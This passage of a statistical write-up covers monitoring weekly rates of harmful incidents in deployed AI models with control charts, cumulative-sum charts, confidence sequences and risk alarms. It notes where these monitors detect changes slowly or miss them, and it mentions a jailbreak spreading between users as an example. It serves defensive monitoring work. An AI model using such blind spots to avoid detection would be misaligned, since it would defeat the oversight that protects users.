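Suppose a category has averaged 70 incidents per 100,000 over 52 weeks. As in the sexual-content example, suppose the weekly rate has a variance of 700, of which 225 comes from real changes in the rate, and the long-run variance is 1,750. If the Newey-West estimate is exactly right, the standard error of the mean is √(1,750/52) = 5.8. With the fixed-b critical value of 2.54, the interval for the long-run rate is 70 ± 15, or 55 to 85.

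Next week's rate will differ from 70 because that week has its own variation and because the 52-week average has an error of its own. The 95% prediction interval is approximately

70 ± 1.96 × √(700 + 34) = 70 ± 53,

or 17 to 123. A rate of 100 next week would be far outside the interval for the mean, yet only 1.1 standard deviations above the average. Even if nothing changes, next week's rate has a nearly 60% chance of falling outside 55 to 85.

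More weeks of data would narrow the interval for the mean, but the half-width of the prediction interval would stay above 51. Grading more responses each week could reduce that half-width to about 29, which is what real changes in the rate would produce on their own. Giving more weight to recent weeks barely helps here, because sampling error hides most of the real changes. The best forecast from past rates has a typical error of 25.6, compared with 26.5 for always forecasting the long-run mean.

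A developer can use the prediction interval as an alarm, but it is slow to detect small changes. If the rate rises permanently from 70 to 90, only about 11% of weeks will exceed 123. Methods designed for detection either set stricter limits for single weeks or combine evidence from several weeks.

### Control charts on residuals

Factories have monitored production with control charts since the 1920s. The basic version, the Shewhart chart, plots each measurement against limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. If weekly measurements are independent and normally distributed, the chart gives a false alarm once every 370 weeks on average.

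Many control charts estimate the standard deviation from the differences between successive measurements. Positive autocorrelation makes these differences smaller, so the chart's limits are too close together. With an autocorrelation of 0.7, about one week in ten falls outside the limits even when the underlying rate hasn't changed.

In 1988, Alwan and Roberts proposed fitting a time-series model and plotting its residuals. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the chart's three-standard-deviation limits work as intended. In *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*, Wardell studies how long this chart takes to give an alarm after the mean shifts. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* compares the method with traditional charts for the ARMA(1,1) model, which has one autoregressive term and one moving-average term. This model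 suits incident rates because a first-order autoregression plus independent sampling error has that form.

Residual charts can be slow to detect a lasting jump in the rate if they miss it in the first week. For example, in a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.7 and no sampling error, each residual is this week's deviation minus 0.7 times last week's. If the rate jumps by two of its standard deviations and stays there, the first residual is on average 2.8 residual standard deviations too high, which gives a 42% chance of an alarm. From the next week on, the model's forecast includes most of the increase, so the residuals average only 0.84 standard deviations too high and the chance of an alarm falls to 1.5% a week. A chart that misses the jump in the first week therefore takes another 65 weeks on average to detect it.

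A chart of the rates themselves can work better than a chart of residuals when a cause builds up gradually, as *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* explains. For example, a jailbreak that spreads from user to user might add one residual standard deviation to each week's shock. The residual chart would then have a 2% chance of an alarm each week. The rate itself would climb over a couple of months to 2.4 standard deviations above its mean. At that level, a correctly scaled chart of rates would have a 27% chance of an alarm each week.

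Both charts need a reliable baseline. An estimate of the standard deviation from 14 independent weeks is typically off by about 20%. If it is 20% too low, false alarms come once in 61 weeks instead of once in 370. The baseline can also become outdated. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that fixed baselines are useless for groups of interacting AI agents, which drift naturally. The weekly rates in the OpenAI study also changed a lot within each deployment. The developer can keep updating the baseline, but it will then also follow a slow, harmful rise in the rate. It therefore makes sense to set a fixed ceiling too.

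### Cumulative-sum charts

The cumulative-sum chart, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses over many weeks. Let zₜ be the number of standard deviations by which week t's rate exceeds the baseline. Starting from zero, compute

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and give an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the increase that the developer wants to detect. In ordinary weeks, zₜ − k is negative on average and C stays near zero. After a lasting rise, C climbs steadily.

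If the weeks are independent, the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives a false alarm about once in 930 weeks. It takes about 10 weeks to detect a lasting increase of one standard deviation, whereas a Shewhart chart takes about 44. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this general approach for deployed language models, which is to set the threshold by the false alarms one can tolerate and then try to minimise the delay in detecting a real change.

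The standard thresholds assume independent weeks, and even modest positive autocorrelation makes false alarms much more frequent because the chart adds up runs of high weeks. In the sexual-content example, the measured autocorrelation at one week is only 0.22, but by a rough calculation the average time between false alarms falls from 930 weeks to less than 100. Restoring the 930-week average would require a threshold of about 12, and the chart would then take about 20 weeks to detect an increase of one standard deviation.

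The developer can find the threshold by simulating series with plausible autocorrelation. SAS's *Strategies for Handling Autocorrelation* lists another option, a cumulative-sum chart of the residuals. This chart also reduces the weakness of residual charts after a jump, because small excesses in later weeks add up.

### Confidence sequences

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each week, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. The developer can therefore check the rate every week and stop whenever the answer seems clear.

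Ge and Liu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory*, give a version for autocorrelated data that uses a HAC estimate such as Newey-West. After t weeks, the interval is

x̄ ± √(Ω̂/t) × √[(1 + 1/(at)) × ln((at + 1)/α²)],

where ln is the natural logarithm, α is 0.05 for 95% coverage and a is a positive constant that the developer fixes in advance. The first square root is the usual standard error, and the second replaces 1.96. Setting a = 0.158 makes the interval narrowest, relative to the standard error, at week 52. The multiplier is then 3.04, and it changes little over the following year.

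Another way to allow for repeated looks is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the checks. For an unlimited number of checks, the shares have to shrink, for example in proportion to 1/t². At week 52 the multipliers are as follows:

| Method | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| One planned analysis | 1.96 |
| Confidence sequence | 3.04 |
| Bonferroni for 52 planned checks | 3.30 |
| Bonferroni for unlimited checks | 4.39 |

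The confidence sequence is 55% wider than the interval for one planned analysis. Matching the width of that interval would take about 2.4 times as many weeks. The multiplier of 3.04 also doesn't account for the noise in Ω̂, so a short series would need an even wider interval.

Coverage is only approximate, and it becomes more accurate as observations accumulate. In Ge and Liu's simulations with moderate dependence, it became adequate after about 50 observations. At one observation a week, that takes about 50 weeks, which is longer than any of the deployments in the OpenAI study. For processes with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9 or −0.9, Ge and Liu started checking only at observation 500. The theory allows the variance to change over time, but not lasting trends or jumps in the mean.

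Kutta and Shao (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization*, avoid estimating the long-run variance. One of their methods measures how much the running average has varied so far. After n weeks it computes

V² = (1/n²) × the sum of k²(x̄ₖ − x̄ₙ)² for k from 1 to n,

where x̄ₖ is the average of the first k weeks. V² is half the Newey-West estimate with S equal to the series length, so it stays noisy however long the series gets. As with fixed-b critical values, a simulated multiplier allows for that noise. The developer doesn't have to choose S, but the series must be stationary and the method also needs an initial period without checks.

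Confidence sequences for the average of all weeks are slow to detect a late change. Suppose the rate in the example jumps from 70 to 110 after week 40. By week 52 the average has risen by only 9, while the half-width is 18. Even if the jump leaves Ω̂ unchanged, the interval doesn't exclude 70 until about week 66, which is 26 weeks after the jump. The cumulative-sum chart with the raised threshold would typically detect the jump in about 12 weeks.

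One remedy is to start a new confidence sequence every week and raise an alarm when any of them excludes the baseline. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that if each sequence has a false-alarm probability δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ weeks. With δ = 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 weeks, so the developer would need δ of about 1% to guarantee an average of two years. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) instead compares a confidence sequence running forward from the start with one running backward from the latest observation, and raises an alarm when they no longer overlap.

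### Tracking a deployed model's risk

A developer may care less about whether the traffic has changed than about whether the model now does more harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed an alarm for that purpose. It compares a lower bound on the average risk since deployment with an upper bound on the risk measured beforehand, and goes off when

lower bound since deployment > upper bound beforehand + tolerance.

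The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence. If each of the two bounds has an error probability of 2.5%, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%. In a test on distorted images of handwritten digits, shifting the digits' position was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate enough for an alarm.

The method assumes that the losses are independent but allows their distribution to drift. For an incident rate, the loss is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise. Independence is a reasonable assumption if each week's sample is fresh and random, even when the actual rates are autocorrelated. However, the alarm is for the average rate in the traffic so far, not the long-run rate. A bad month can raise that average above the limit even if the system hasn't changed permanently.

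The choice of bound matters a lot for rare incidents. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest option, puts the upper bound for a sample of 200,000 responses about 304 per 100,000 above the measured rate, which is too wide to be useful when that rate is 70 per 100,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance of the data, which are much tighter when incidents are rare.

The original method also needs true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds machine labels and uses a few true ones to correct them. The method assumes independent draws within each period, but the distribution can change freely between periods and the machine labels can be of any quality. In the paper's language-model test, each period had one true label and 15 unlabelled examples. The questions became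 harder at period 200, and the average risk crossed its limit at period 280. The alarm came at about period 500, versus 530 with true labels alone. More accurate machine labels shortened the delay. However, the test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and one true label per period would be far too few for incidents as rare as 70 per 100,000.

*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) allows more dependence between observations. Its method uses e-values, which work like the winnings from a series of bets against the claim that the risk is acceptable. The bettor starts with 1, and if the claim is true, each bet multiplies the money by a factor whose average, given all earlier data, is at most 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%. Each factor may depend on the earlier data, so the observations don't have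 to be independent.

Where a true label is missing, a conformal predictor supplies a set of possible labels, and the method uses the factor for the least favourable label in the set. It then subtracts a penalty based on the miscoverage rate, which is the chance that the true label is outside the set. The factors must be bounded, and the developer has to know the miscoverage rate. In a test on forest-type predictions, the method detected a rise in errors much sooner than a test using only the occasional true labels. It also works with labels that arrive from time to time, whereas an earlier version, *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025), required the developer to choose which cases to label.

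The miscoverage penalty is a serious problem for rare incidents, because a miscoverage rate of 1% adds 1,000 per 100,000 to each side of the paper's interval for a mean. The calibration methods for changing data also tend to control miscoverage on average over a long period, so the penalty can be too small in a particular week.

If the developer accepts the grader's labels, it can use a simpler bet, which *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes for yes-or-no safety events. The developer sets a ceiling p₀ and a higher rate r, then multiplies the running total by r/p₀ for each response with an incident and by (1 − r)/(1 − p₀) for each response without one. The false-alarm guarantee requires only that, in normal operation, the chance of an incident never exceeds p₀, whatever has happened before, so incidents don't have to be independent.

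To meet this condition, the ceiling has to be above the rate's normal movement. If the rate has a mean of 70 and its real movement has a standard deviation of 15, a ceiling of 115 is three standard deviations above the mean. If the rate then rises to 150 and the developer has set r = 150, the total typically reaches 20 after four or five weeks of 14,600 responses each. This alarm isn't designed to detect a lasting rise from 70 to 110, because the rate would stay below the ceiling. The paper averages the bet over many values of r, so the developer doesn't have to guess the new rate. Its values are evenly spaced up to 100%, which is too coarse for incident rates, so a developer should choose values closer to the ceiling.

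### Corrections for many categories

The Bonferroni correction also works across categories, however strongly they are related. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a given week at 5%, each of 20 categories is allowed a 0.25% chance, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.02. To keep it at 5% over a year of 1,040 checks, the multiplier is 4.07. A confidence sequence for each category, with α = 0.0025, has a multiplier of 3.97 at week 52. Going from one category to 20 makes the sequences only about 30% wider.

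Multipliers this large are unreliable for small counts, because the normal distribution understates the chance of a very high count. Suppose a category averages 10.1 incidents a week and its underlying rate is constant. A limit 3.02 standard deviations above the mean gives an alarm at 20 or more incidents. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of this is 0.38%, about three times the intended 0.125% for the upper side. The exact Poisson limit gives an alarm at 22 or more. If the underlying rate also varies from week to week, the limit has to be higher still.

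The developer can divide the 5% unequally. A category such as help with violent crime could get 1%, and the other categories could share the remaining 4%. This gives earlier warning of the most serious harm but slows alarms in the other categories.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. For each category, the developer computes a p-value, which is the chance of a rate at least this extreme if nothing has changed. The developer sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position times 5%/20, and flags that category and all those before it. The procedure is valid for independent categories and for many kinds of positive dependence. It suits a weekly list of categories for people to review, but it doesn't correct for checking every week. If nothing is wrong in any category,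 each week can still have a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over 52 independent weeks can reach 93%.

After an alarm, the developer can grade a second random sample from the same week before changing the product, and judge that week by the new sample alone. If the high rate came from sampling error, the second sample's rate will usually be close to normal. If the second sample's rate is also high, the rate in the week's traffic did rise, and the developer can look for a cause in the conversations.
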